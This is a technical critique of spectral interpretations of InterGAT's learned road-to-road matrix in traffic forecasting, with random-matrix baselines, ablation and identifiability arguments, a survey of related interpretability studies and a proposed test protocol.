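At each time step, a single graph layer with four heads mixes the roads' speeds. Each head has its own M and W and produces 32 features per road. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then processes each road's 128 combined features one time step at a time, keeping a running memory, and a linear layer turns the final memory into a forecast. The GRU treats every road separately, so roads can influence each other only through M. The graph layer has no skip connection, so a road's own speed reaches its forecast only through the diagonal of M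 or by way of other roads.

InterGAT does not use the road graph. Each head's matrix M for Shenzhen has 24,336 entries, and training can adjust all of them, subject to two constraints. First, the model makes M symmetric by replacing it with ½(M + Mᵀ), because Alisetti and colleagues expect relations between roads to run both ways. This assumption is debatable for traffic, since Ghaffari and colleagues argue that a symmetric operator cannot represent the directed spread of congestion. Second, an L1 penalty adds a multiple of Σ|M_ij| to the training loss, which pushes weights towards zero unless they reduce the forecasting error.

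The comparison model, GAT-GRU, has the same GRU but computes its weights with graph attention, masked by the road graph. InterGAT's mean absolute error on 15-minute forecasts was 2.86 in Shenzhen and 3.78 in Los Angeles, compared with 4.61 and 7.03 for GAT-GRU. These are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations below 0.1. InterGAT also took 60 to 70% less time to train.

In Alisetti and colleagues' results, the error fell more at 15 minutes than at 60 minutes, by 1.75 compared with 1.70 in Shenzhen and by 3.25 compared with 2.53 in Los Angeles. They nevertheless write that the largest gains came at 60 minutes, and suggest that the learned matrix captures long-range dependencies.

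### Which matrix has this spectrum?

The paper's equations put M through three steps before it multiplies the features. The first is symmetrizing. The second is LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales each row to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (training can then adjust this scale). The third is softmax. The spectrum that Alisetti and colleagues report for Shenzhen runs from about −0.2 to 0.25, which fits only the first of the three resulting matrices:

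| Matrix | Negative entries | Eigenvalues | What an L1 penalty can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| After symmetrizing | Possible | Real, of any size | Shrink the entries |
| After LayerNorm | In every row | About −25 to 25 if the entries are random | Concentrate each row, but not shrink it |
| After softmax | Impossible | Largest is exactly 1 | Nothing |
| As reported | Possible | −0.2 to 0.25 | 50 to 70% of entries are near zero |

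After softmax, the absolute values in each row sum to one, so the penalty would be the same for every matrix. The top eigenvector would also be constant, but the reported one has a single dominant road. The decomposed matrix is therefore almost certainly the symmetrized one. The meaning of its spectrum depends on how the model then uses that matrix, and the paper describes that use inconsistently.

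The matrix may multiply the features directly. In their section on efficiency, Alisetti and colleagues attribute InterGAT's speed partly to eliminating the row-wise softmax, which contradicts their equations but is consistent with their spectrum. If the matrix does multiply the features directly, its eigenvalues describe how the layer mixes traffic speeds, and a negative weight subtracts one road's features from another's. The matrix's overall sign and scale would still be arbitrary, because W can compensate for both.

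If LayerNorm and softmax follow, the reported eigenvalues describe raw scores. Multiplying all of M by 0.1 would then leave the forecasts almost unchanged, because LayerNorm restores the scale. Training could therefore reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking M, without making the layer more selective. A score near zero also wouldn't mean that a link is absent. Suppose that 60% of the scores in a row are zero and the rest are normally distributed around zero. After LayerNorm and softmax, each zero becomes a weight of about 0.0032, half of what it would be if all links were weighted equally, and the links with zero scores together carry 30% of the row's weight.

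There is also a hint that the model adds M to ordinary attention scores. The paper's ablation study replaces M with other matrices, including a matrix of zeros. Alisetti and colleagues label that version "No bias - standard dense attention", and its error is identical to GAT-GRU's. If M multiplied the features directly, a matrix of zeros would pass on nothing, and all roads would get the same forecast. But adding a matrix this small could hardly explain the results. No entry of a symmetric matrix can exceed its largest absolute eigenvalue, here 0.25, and the root mean square of the entries can be at most 0.02. Adding values of that size before a softmax would typically change the attention weights by 2% or less.

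The paper links to an anonymized copy of its code, which could settle the matter. Its preprint record lists only one version, from June 1, 2025. No independent replication appears to exist.

### Eigenvalues and rank

Alisetti and colleagues describe the spectrum as smooth and nearly full, with a rank of 155 out of a possible 156. They contrast this with graph attention networks, where oversmoothing or poor regularization can lower the rank of the attention weights.

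By the semicircle law, a random symmetric matrix with 156 rows and an entry standard deviation of 0.009 has eigenvalues from about −0.22 to 0.22. This holds even if the entries aren't normally distributed and more than half of them are zero. So the reported range is about what noise of that size would produce. Noise would also produce about this range if the model applies all of its equations, because random scores that pass through LayerNorm and softmax give one eigenvalue of 1 and leave most of the others between about −0.21 and 0.21.

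The range alone cannot show that the matrix is noise, because the standard deviation of 0.009 was chosen here to match it. The Frobenius norm, which Alisetti and colleagues plot for each head during training, provides an independent check. Dividing it by 156 gives the root-mean-square entry. A norm of about 1.4 would correspond to 0.009 and so to pure noise, while a much smaller norm would mean that the outermost eigenvalues stand out from the rest. A histogram of the eigenvalues before training would also help, since the paper doesn't state how large the initial random entries were.

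Random matrices have full rank too, so only the one missing dimension needs explaining. It could come from the cut-off for counting an eigenvalue as zero. In the random matrix above, eigenvalues near zero are about 0.002 apart, so a cut-off of 0.001 would typically exclude one. Or the L1 penalty may have removed every weight of one road in this head, which would leave a row and a column of zeros.

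### High energy at low eigenvalues

Next, Alisetti and colleagues used the Laplacian of the learned matrix to calculate the Dirichlet energy of each eigenvector. The eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues had the highest energy. They concluded that the most predictive patterns "emphasize sharp contrasts across key node pairs" and do not vary smoothly over the roads.

Most of this result follows from algebra, because the energy is a weighted average of the row sums, minus the eigenvalue. For the random matrix with a standard deviation of 0.009, the energies would typically lie within about 0.013 of a falling straight line, while the eigenvalues span 0.45.

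The experiments do not support the word "predictive". Alisetti and colleagues did not remove any eigenvector and measure the effect on the forecasts, so they cannot rank the eigenvectors by how much the forecasts depend on them. The eigenvalues do not provide this ranking either. The lowest ones, at about −0.2, are among the largest in absolute value, but the highest one is larger still at 0.25, and its eigenvector is at the low-energy end of the plot.

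Computing the energies on Shenzhen's road graph instead would be more informative. Sharp contrasts between adjacent roads would then be a finding about traffic, or at least about how the model uses the roads.

### Eigenvectors that sit on one road

The paper compares each eigenvector's inverse participation ratio (IPR) with 1/N, which is 0.0064 for 156 roads, but random directions have an average IPR of 0.019, with a standard deviation of about 0.0025. The highest IPR among 156 random eigenvectors would be near 0.03, so only values clearly above that need an explanation.

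Alisetti and colleagues found a few eigenvectors with high IPR in the middle of the spectrum and mostly low values at both ends. They interpret the concentrated eigenvectors as patterns focused on a small set of key roads, the "most discriminative nodes". But the eigenvalues in the middle of this spectrum are close to zero, and a concentrated eigenvector there can instead mark a road that has little or no weight in the matrix. For example, if a fifth sensor joins the four-node example and all weights to and from it are zero, the new matrix has the eigenvector (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), with eigenvalue 0 and an IPR of 1. An L1 penalty makes such roads more likely, and a road with no weight in one head can still get its forecast through the other three. Checking the matrix rows for these roads would show which explanation is right.

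A single road dominates the top eigenvector, which would be very unlikely in a dense random matrix. Alisetti and colleagues interpret the top eigenvector as concentrated attention on key regions that amplifies the signal of particular nodes. They interpret the second and third eigenvectors as global relationships.

A single large self-weight could produce the same result. If a random matrix has eigenvalues from −0.2 to 0.2 and one road is given a weight of 0.2 on itself, the rule for a random matrix plus a pattern predicts a top eigenvalue of 0.2 + 0.1²/0.2 = 0.25 and an eigenvector with 75% of its squared entries on that road. This matches both ends of the reported range and the dominant road. The match does not prove that the trained matrix has this form, but its diagonal is easy to check.

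A road with strong links to many others but no weight on itself, like the hub of a star graph, would usually have at most half of the eigenvector. If the dominant road's share is well above half, the eigenvector mostly shows that the model uses that road's past speed to predict its future speed. That would fit with amplifying one node's signal, but it would not be a relation between roads.

Alisetti and colleagues also attribute the mixture of concentrated and spread-out eigenvectors to having several heads. But a single matrix can have both kinds, as this one does, so the mixture is not evidence that different heads have learned patterns at different scales.

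### Near-zero weights and road communities

During training, the share of entries below 0.0001 in absolute value rose quickly and settled between 50 and 70%, depending on the head. Alisetti and colleagues take this as a sign that the model finds hidden structure early and suppresses weak or redundant interactions.

Noise is not a good explanation here, because fewer than 1% of entries would be that small in a matrix of normally distributed entries with a standard deviation of 0.009. The L1 penalty is a sufficient explanation, since it is designed to shrink weights. The remaining 30 to 50% is still a large number of links, between 47 and 78 per road on average. The paper's heatmaps look much sparser because they show only the top 2% of entries, about three per road, which would make any matrix look sparse.

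To find out where the larger weights are, Alisetti and colleagues divided the road graph into communities by spectral clustering. They then compared the average learned weight within communities, μ_intra, with the average between them, μ_inter:

contrast = (μ_intra − μ_inter) / μ_inter

They averaged the result over divisions into 2 to 32 communities. The four heads scored 1.49, 0.76, 0.64 and 3.27, so in the fourth head the average weight within communities was about 4.3 times the average between them. They concluded that some heads specialize in communities, while others capture more diffuse relations.

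This is potentially the strongest interpretive result, because the model never received the road graph and nothing in the algebra forces its weights to be higher within road communities. But the contrast is calculated by dividing by the average weight, which may be close to zero, and a small denominator makes any difference look large. In a symmetric matrix, the average entry is at most the largest eigenvalue divided by N, so the average weight in the decomposed matrix is at most 0.25/156, or 0.0016. It can be even smaller if positive and negative weights cancel.

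If the weights were random with mean zero and the roads formed ten equal communities, the ratio μ_intra/μ_inter would be 4.3 or more about one time in five, so a ratio that high in a single head is weak evidence. The positive contrasts in all four heads are stronger evidence, because they would occur together about 3% of the time under the same assumptions. Shuffling the road labels many times and recalculating the contrast each time would give a proper baseline for the trained matrices.

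Self-weights could also raise the contrast if μ_intra includes the diagonal, which the paper does not specify. For example, a matrix in which every road has the same weight on every other road and ten times that weight on itself has no community structure. Yet dividing its roads into two communities gives a contrast of 0.12, and dividing them into 32 gives about 1.8, because self-weights make up a larger part of the average in small communities.

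Alisetti and colleagues go further and write that the matrix identifies "functional clusters", groups of roads that play similar roles in prediction even when they are not adjacent. The contrast cannot test this because its communities come from the road graph. One could look for such groups by clustering the learned matrix and comparing the result with the road communities.

### What the ablation shows

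The ablation study replaces the learned matrix with five alternatives. These are the errors at 15 minutes in Shenzhen:

| Matrix | Separately trained weights? | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | No | 4.61 |
| Road adjacency | No | 4.59 |
| All pairs within a road community | No | 4.63 |
| Trained weights times road adjacency | Yes | 3.06 |
| Trained weights times covariance of the roads' features | Yes | 3.01 |
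| Trained weights, symmetrized (InterGAT) | Yes | 2.86 |

Trained weights on the road adjacency account for 1.55 of the 1.75 improvement over ordinary attention, or 88%. If the product is elementwise, this version has no weights between unconnected roads, so the freedom to link distant roads would explain at most the remaining 12% or so. That difference of 0.21 is probably real, because it is several times the standard deviation between InterGAT's runs.

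The paper writes the product as W · A without specifying the kind of product. An ordinary matrix product would change the conclusion, because each row of W · A would be a combination of the rows of A with trained weights. If A is invertible, such combinations can produce any matrix, including one with strong links between distant roads.

The errors are near 4.6 without separately trained weights and near 3 with them. Separately trained weights let the layer treat every road differently. Attention weights depend on the speeds and a few shared parameters, so without a mask, the layer treats two roads with identical readings the same, even if one is a fast through road that happens to be congested. Part of InterGAT's advantage may come from distinguishing individual roads. If so, the rows of M partly encode what is typical of each road.

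The community matrix also gives every road a weight of zero on itself, because its definition excludes i = j. A model that cannot directly use a road's own recent speed is at a disadvantage in forecasting that road's speed, however good its communities are. The road adjacency matrix has the same problem if its diagonal is zero, and so does GAT-GRU if it uses that matrix as its mask without adding self-connections.

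### A forecast without any graph

The ablation does not include a model in which roads exchange no information. Two earlier papers from a single research group tested one on both datasets, also using 80% of the data for training. *T-GCN* (2018) and its successor *A3T-GCN* (2020) both report errors for a GRU that uses only the roads' histories:

| Model | Shenzhen, 15 min | Shenzhen, 60 min | Los Angeles, 15 min | Los Angeles, 60 min |
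|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-GRU | 4.61 | 4.67 | 7.03 | 7.35 |
| InterGAT | 2.86 | 2.97 | 3.78 | 4.82 |
| GRU without a graph (*T-GCN*) | 2.68 | 2.74 | 3.06 | 4.52 |
| GRU without a graph (*A3T-GCN*) | 2.60 | 2.77 | 3.06 | 4.52 |

The GRU without a graph has lower errors than InterGAT in every column. The two papers' Los Angeles results agree to four decimal places, so they are probably the same experiment reported twice. The length of training also differed, with 3,000 passes through the data in the *T-GCN* experiments and at most 100 for InterGAT. Some baselines in these papers need caution too, since the error for predicting the historical average in Shenzhen is 5.50 in one and 2.78 in the other. The comparison can't show that InterGAT's matrix is useless, but it suggests that GAT-GRU is a weak baseline. In Los Angeles, GAT-GRU's error at 15 minutes is more than twice that of a model with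 no graph.

Evidence on how much a graph helps in traffic forecasting is mixed. In *T-GCN*, adding the road graph to the GRU lowered the root-mean-square error at 15 minutes by 3% in Shenzhen and 2% in Los Angeles, but slightly raised the mean absolute error in both. *Spatial-Temporal Tensor Graph Convolutional Network for Traffic Prediction* (2021) reports a larger benefit on the same datasets, with R², the share of variance explained, about 8% higher than a GRU's. In *Incremental Predictive Value of Spatial Graph Structure in Hourly Istanbul Traffic Forecasting* (2026), adding the physical road network gave no reliable advantage over a strong model of each road's history. One explanation it offers is that the relationships the graph model learns may already contain some of the same information.

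The direct test for InterGAT would be to train the same model with M restricted to its diagonal, so that the forecast for each road uses only that road's speeds. If the error stayed near 2.86, the matrix's benefit to forecasting would come from the self-weights, and the eigenvectors would reveal little about how roads affect each other. If the error rose well above 2.86, the increase would measure how much the model gains from the links between roads.

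## Whether the spectrum shows real relations and what the model uses

An interpretation such as "these two groups of roads influence each other, and the model relies on this" makes three claims at once. They need different evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The trained matrix has this pattern | Comparison with random, untrained and retrained matrices |
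| The pattern matches relations in the world | Relations known independently, from artificial data or from experiments |
| The network's predictions depend on the pattern | Removing the pattern and measuring the predictions again |

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested all three on Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in 30 million cells. The nodes are genes, so a large attention weight might mean that one gene regulates another. The attention matrices in early layers matched known interactions between proteins, and those in late layers matched known gene regulation.

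Kendiukhov compared attention with the results of experiments in which biologists turned down one gene at a time and recorded which others changed. Attention weights identified the affected genes with a score of 0.704, where 0.5 is chance, and plain correlation between the genes' activity scored 0.703. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies, which ignores the altered gene, scored 0.881. Adding attention weights to a model built on such single-gene properties lowered its score of 0.895 by 0.0004. In a second cell type, attention clearly beat correlation, by 0.747 to 0.658, but variance did better than both, at 0.866.

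Kendiukhov then switched off the 50 attention heads, out of 324, that best matched known regulation. The score fell from 0.704 to 0.701, which is not a significant change, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. The 50 "regulatory" heads do affect the model's direct outputs, which changed 23 times as much when these heads were switched off as when 50 random heads were. Anyone who claims that predictions depend on a pattern therefore has to specify which predictions.

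### Why good predictions do not identify M

A layer's output depends on M only through the product M H. If Z is a matrix for which Z H = 0 on every training input, then

(M + Z) H = M H

and M + Z fits the data exactly as well as M. Such a Z exists whenever some pattern across the nodes never occurs in the data. If the inputs span only r of the N possible directions, each row of M can change in N − r independent ways without affecting the loss. This comes on top of the freedom to change the sign of both M and W.

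Suppose sensors 1 and 2 in the four-node example always have identical readings. Both then contribute the same number x to the update of node i, which contains (M_i1 + M_i2)x. The data determine the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between them. These four matrices give the same output for every possible input of this kind:

| Weights on sensors 1 and 2 | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Eigenvalues |
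|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original | 0, 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, −1, −1 | −1, −1, 0, 2 | −1, −1, 2, 0 | 4, 0, −2, −2 |
| Split equally | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, 0, 2 | −1, −1, 2, 0 | 4, 0, 0, −2 |
| All on sensor 1 | 2, 0, −1, −1 | 2, 0, −1, −1 | −2, 0, 0, 2 | −2, 0, 2, 0 | 4, 0, 0, −2 |
| Large and opposite | 6, −4, −1, −1 | −4, 6, −1, −1 | −1, −1, 0, 2 | −1, −1, 2, 0 | 10, 4, 0, −2 |

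The last matrix has the leading eigenvector (1, −1, 0, 0), which strongly contrasts the first two sensors even though their readings never differ. The matrix is symmetric, so a symmetry constraint like InterGAT's would not rule it out.

The eigenvalues 4, 0 and −2 appear in all four matrices because each of these eigenvalues has an eigenvector v with equal entries for sensors 1 and 2. The data can contain such patterns, and Z v = 0 for all of them, so M + Z has the same eigenvalue for v as M. The fourth eigenvalue depends on how M acts on the difference between the two sensors. That difference is always zero in the data, so the eigenvalue could be any number.

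Regularization then affects this part of the spectrum. A penalty on squared weights favours the equal split, because 1² + 1² is less than 0² + 2². An L1 penalty rules out the large opposite weights but is the same for 0 + 2 and 1 + 1. If sensor 1's readings were always 1% higher than sensor 2's, the L1 penalty would move all the weight to sensor 1, because a slightly smaller weight there has the same effect. With no penalty and no symmetry constraint, M_i1 and M_i2 get identical gradients, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value throughout training.

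An attention network without a mask always produces the equal split, whatever the true relations are, because it treats sensors with identical features alike.

An analyst can remove the undetermined part before computing the spectrum. If P is the projection onto the directions that occur in the data, M P gives the same outputs as M on the data and ignores directions orthogonal to those. In the example, M P is the matrix with the equal split. Real sensors are rarely identical, but many are nearly identical, so the analyst has to choose how much the data must vary along a direction for P to keep it.

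Prasse and Van Mieghem (2020), in *Predicting Dynamics on Networks Hardly Depends on the Topology*, simulated six processes on real networks, including an epidemic on a network of face-to-face contacts. They knew the equations but not the links, so they estimated the links from an initial period and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were accurate for five of the processes, but only for a while for the sixth, a set of coupled oscillators. Yet the estimated links were hardly better than chance at distinguishing real links from absent ones.

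The reason was that the states of all the nodes moved together in a few patterns, about 15 of which were enough to describe each process well. In an epidemic on 1,000 nodes, the numerical rank of the equations for a node's incoming weights was never above 32, so those weights could change in at least 968 directions with practically no effect. Prasse and Van Mieghem also warn that the estimated network may be useless if the process starts from a different state, because other patterns then appear. Keliger and Horváth (2026) have since proved in *Why is it easier to predict the epidemic curve* that, for one epidemic model on large networks, prediction is robust while reconstruction is ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny errors in the data can change the reconstructed network completely.

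### When the graph itself is random

Manenti, Zambon and Alippi (2024), in *Learning Latent Graph Structures and their Uncertainty*, studied a related problem in which links come and go at random, as when roads close. Each graph is a matrix of zeros and ones, and the model has to learn both the probability of each link and how to make predictions from the graph.

Training usually compares a single predicted value with the observed one. Manenti and colleagues prove that this point-prediction loss is minimized whenever the model's output distribution has the right summary value, which is the median for absolute error and the mean for squared error. Incorrect distributions over graphs can have the same summary value as the correct one. For example, suppose traffic moves at 70 when a certain road is open and at 40 when it is closed, and the road is open 75% of the time. The median speed is 70.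 A model that puts the chance of an open road at 51% or 99% also predicts 70, so its absolute error is the same. Minimizing squared error would determine the probability in this case, because only 75% gives the correct mean of 62.5. With two roads of equal effect, however, it would determine only the sum of their probabilities.

Their experiment used artificial graphs with 12 nodes, in which each possible link had a probability of either 0 or 0.75. They varied the model's value for the 0.75 probability from 0.5 to 1 and measured the mean absolute error. Losses were statistically equivalent for all values from 0.725 to 1.

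They propose comparing whole distributions of outputs instead, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

E[κ(y, y′)] − 2E[κ(y, ŷ)] + E[κ(ŷ, ŷ′)]

Here y and y′ are independent outputs of the real process for the same input, ŷ and ŷ′ are independent outputs of the model, and κ measures how similar two outputs are. With a suitable κ, the expression is zero only if the two distributions match. To estimate it, the model draws several graphs for each input and makes a prediction from each. This loss had a clear minimum near 0.75, and training with it brought the average error in the link probabilities below 0.04.

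Manenti and colleagues prove that a distributional loss of zero guarantees the right distribution over graphs, under four conditions:

- The model can represent both the true distribution and the true prediction function.
- The measure of discrepancy is zero only for identical distributions.
- For some inputs that occur with positive probability, any two different graphs give different outputs.
- The rest of the network already equals the true prediction function.

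The last condition excludes models that produce the same outputs in a different way, for example by treating a 1 in the matrix as a missing link. In the experiments, training the rest of the network at the same time also worked, although the theorem does not cover this.

These results concern random binary graphs. A dense matrix such as InterGAT's is a single set of numbers, so there is no distribution to estimate and the proposed loss does not apply directly. As with random graphs, reaching the lowest possible prediction error does not identify a unique matrix. But the requirement that different graphs give different outputs is much harder to meet with a dense matrix. For example, if a node has four possible neighbours with readings of 50.3, 60.1, 20.7 and 30.2, each of the 16 possible sets of neighbours has a different sum, so one output identifies the set. If the weights can be any real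 numbers, infinitely many combinations produce the same output, and identifying the weights takes four linearly independent inputs.

### Checking relations against outside information

Many papers check a learned graph against something already known about the nodes. In *Learning Graph Structures and Uncertainty for Accurate and Calibrated Time-series Forecasting*, Kamarthi, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that their model linked stocks in the same sector. On two traffic datasets, its graph correlated more strongly with the distances between sensors than other models' graphs did. This is some evidence that the graph shows real relations, but nearby sensors have similar readings, so simple correlations between the readings might match the distances just as well.

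Mo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Adjacency Learning for Spatiotemporal Prediction Over Graphs*, set a stricter standard for links between areas. They kept a link only if one area's past still helped to explain another's future after accounting for the histories of the other areas. They then used the resulting matrix to forecast weekly visits to 172 areas of New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a test period whose patterns differed from those in training. The average error was 0.243, compared with 0.273 for a correlation matrix, 0.322 for a distance matrix and 0.334 for an attention matrix. This is encouraging because real relations should persist through such a shift better than coincidental ones. But several matrices could achieve the same error, so the result is weaker evidence than experiments like those on genes, which change one node and observe the others. A planned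 road closure could allow a similar experiment on traffic.

### Which attention weights affect a prediction

Even if a weight reflects a real relation, it may have little effect on a given prediction. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, compared two ways to turn attention weights into a score for each edge. The usual method averages an edge's weight over the layers. Their method, GAtt, follows the computation tree, which contains every path by which information reaches the node whose label the network is predicting. For target node v in a network with L layers, the score of the edge from i to j is

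φ = Σ_m [M_L ⋯ M_(m+1)]_vj [M_m]_ji

where M_m is the attention matrix of layer m, and the product in the first bracket is the identity matrix when m = L. The formula multiplies the edge's weight in each layer by the share of node j's information that goes on to reach v.

Averaging and GAtt give very different scores even in the four-node example. Suppose two layers both have the applied matrix and node 1 is the target. The edges from 2 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 3 all have a weight of 0.810 in both layers, so averaging scores them equally. GAtt gives them 0.899, 0.656 and 0.033. The last score is so low because hardly any of node 3's information reaches node 1.

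Shin and colleagues tested the scores on seven real datasets. For 100 random nodes in each, they weakened one edge at a time and measured how much the probability of the predicted label fell. The table shows the correlation between this drop and the edge's score in two-layer networks with one head:

| Dataset | Original network, GAtt | Original network, average | GATv2, GAtt | GATv2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
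| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Random scores had correlations between −0.08 and 0.06. GAtt was much better than averaging in the original graph attention network, but neither method predicted the size of the drop well in GATv2. GAtt still predicted well which edges would change GATv2's chosen label, scoring 0.96 on Cora compared with 0.62 for averaging, where 0.5 is chance.

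The low correlations may be partly due to how they weakened edges. They set an edge's raw score to zero so that softmax would still produce valid weights, but this can strengthen an edge whose score was negative. In row 1 of the four-node example, changing one score from −1 to 0 raises that edge's weight from 0.040 to 0.102. The original network's LeakyReLU shrinks negative scores towards zero, while GATv2's scores can be strongly negative, so this procedure could strengthen more edges in GATv2.

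They also used two artificial datasets with known relevant edges. These edges form house-shaped patterns in the first dataset and the path of an infection in the second. With three layers, GAtt scored 0.96 and 1.00 at identifying these edges in the original network, while averaging scored 0.80 and 0.88. In GATv2, GAtt scored 0.96 and 0.86, while averaging scored 0.79 and 0.47.

Some of GAtt's success must come from the graph's structure, since edges close to the target node appear on more paths. Applying the same formula with equal weights for all neighbours would show how much the learned weights add, but the main comparisons don't include this test. Whatever its result, an eigendecomposition of layer-averaged attention starts from a matrix that explains individual predictions poorly.

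### Features or connections

A network might also ignore the connections and rely on each node's own features. Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi (2026), in *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks*, designed a layer that makes this choice visible. Its node-mixing matrix is

R = (p(L) + Q)⁻¹Q

where L is the normalized Laplacian of the given graph, p is a trained polynomial, and Q is a diagonal matrix with a positive number q_i for each node. A second network computes these numbers from the graph and the features. Where q_i is large, node i keeps its own features. Where q_i is small, the graph determines its output. If every q_i is very large, R is close to the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are close to 1.

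Tremblay and colleagues tested the layer on tasks where they knew which information was useful. When counting green nodes, the network learned large values of q_i everywhere and was 100% accurate. When detecting a triangle in graphs whose nodes all had the same features, it learned mostly small values and averaged 95% accuracy. In artificial graphs with two communities, the typical q_i fell from large to small as the researchers moved the useful signal from the features to the connections.

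They also prove that R determines p and Q, apart from a common scale factor. This is an advantage over an unrestricted N by N matrix, whose entries have no such built-in meaning. However, the proof starts from a known R and does not show that the data determine R. Different training runs found different explanations for the triangle task. A large q_i also doesn't mean that the network ignored the graph, because the second network may have used the graph to compute q_i.

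### Studies that removed components

No published study, including the InterGAT paper, appears to have removed individual eigencomponents from a graph network's learned node-to-node matrix and measured the effect on its predictions. Several studies have done something similar with other matrices.

Removing the component with the largest eigenvalue can improve node classification, as *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions* (2024) found with a fixed adjacency matrix. On artificial graphs with 2,000 nodes, the ordinary network performed poorly after many rounds of averaging, while the one without that component kept its accuracy. *Beyond Low-Pass Filters* (2021) kept only one learned filter of a fixed graph at a time, and accuracy dropped by similar amounts whichever filter it kept.

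*Eigen Analysis of Self-Attention and its Reconstruction from Partial Computation* (2021) approximated the attention scores of the language model BERT at run time, using either a few eigenvectors or a few exact scores. Accuracy at filling in missing words fell from 66.0% to between 50.8% and 61.0%, so a model can depend on the weaker components too.

In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed singular components from the matrices that transformers use to compute attention scores. These matrices relate features rather than nodes, but the result is relevant to both kinds of matrix. Singular value alone was a poor guide to which components mattered for the model's performance. A better ranking multiplied each singular value by a measure of how much real inputs vary along the component. The original model scored 70.8 on one question-answering task. With components removed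 from four layers, it scored 59.8 using this ranking and 20.7 using singular values alone, even though the singular-value version kept more components.

The same idea works for a node-mixing matrix. The component σ_k u_k w_kᵀ adds σ_k u_k(w_kᵀH) to M H, so its size in the output is σ_k times the length of w_kᵀH. In the raw four-node matrix, with speeds of 50, 60, 20 and 30, the component for the contrast between the roads has size 120, and the component for each within-pair difference has size 14. The first is more than eight times as large, although its singular value is only twice as large (4 compared with 2). If sensors 1 and 2 always agree, the component for their difference has size zero, whatever its singular value.

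### A test protocol

These studies suggest four tests for a spectral interpretation. All four require the analyst to choose the matrix, component and prediction task in advance, because searching many heads and eigenvectors will turn up striking patterns by chance.

1. Plant known relations in artificial data and check whether the method recovers them. For example, generate readings with x(t+1) = 0.2 M x(t) + noise, where M is the raw four-node matrix. The patterns then have multipliers of 0.8, 0, −0.4 and −0.4, and independent noise at each sensor makes all four appear in the data. Giving sensors 1 and 2 the same starting value and the same noise makes them identical, so the multiplier for their difference should become impossible to recover. A realistic test needs as many nodes as the real data and similar correlations between them. It should also include a dataset with no relations, to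 see how often the method finds some anyway. The noisy graphs that Khalafi and colleagues restored are another possible source of data, because the clean graph is known.

2. Train the network with several random seeds and compare the leading subspaces. The number of eigenvectors, k, should end at a clear gap in the spectrum, because the Davis–Kahan theorem gives no useful guarantee without one. The angles between two runs' subspaces come from V̂ᵀV, as before. For random subspaces, their squared cosines average k/N, which is 0.014 for three eigenvectors and 207 sensors. With softmax, the constant eigenvector must be left out because it is the same in every run. Agreement between seeds shows that a pattern is stable, not that it is real, since a penalty on squared weights would produce the same equal split each time.

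3. Compare the trained matrix with controls. The basic control is an untrained network with the same mask and inputs. Shuffling the entries of M tests the spectrum, while shuffling the node labels tests a match with road communities or other outside information. The two are not interchangeable, because relabelling the nodes leaves every eigenvalue unchanged. In Kendiukhov's study, shuffled networks that kept each regulator's number of links already scored 0.69 at matching known regulation, compared with 0.76 for the real one. For traffic, a stronger control is to retrain the network after shifting each sensor's history by a different number of whole days. This keeps the daily rhythm but breaks any direct influence between roads.

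4. Remove one component and measure the error on new data. This means replacing M with M − σ_k u_k w_kᵀ, without retraining. For comparison, subtract σ_k r sᵀ many times, where r and s are random vectors of length one, so the change to the matrix has the same size. A second set of random changes should match the change in M H instead, because a component that carries most of the input will matter more than a random one almost automatically. The pattern is important to the network if removing it does more damage than nearly all the random changes of both kinds.

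Two recent studies of transformers support the use of matched controls. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) edited the singular values of a model's internal states and compared the effect with that of random edits of the same size. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) found that removing weak singular components from attention weights had opposite effects on feature rank in trained and untrained networks. In its two settings, it attributed 76% and 83% of the effect to which directions remained rather than to the matrix's smaller size.

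Softmax produces only positive weights, but removing a component from its output can make some of them negative. For example, removing the contrast between the pairs from the applied four-node matrix changes row 1 to −0.100, 0.600, 0.250 and 0.250. The later layers have never received input mixed with negative weights, so they may fail only because that input is unfamiliar. Removing the component from the raw scores, before softmax, avoids this problem but also changes the other eigenvalues. If both versions of the test do more damage than their controls, the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

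If removing the pattern from one head doesn't hurt performance, other heads may carry the same information. Removing the pattern from every head at once would test this. Retraining the network with the pattern blocked instead tests whether the task can be done without it.
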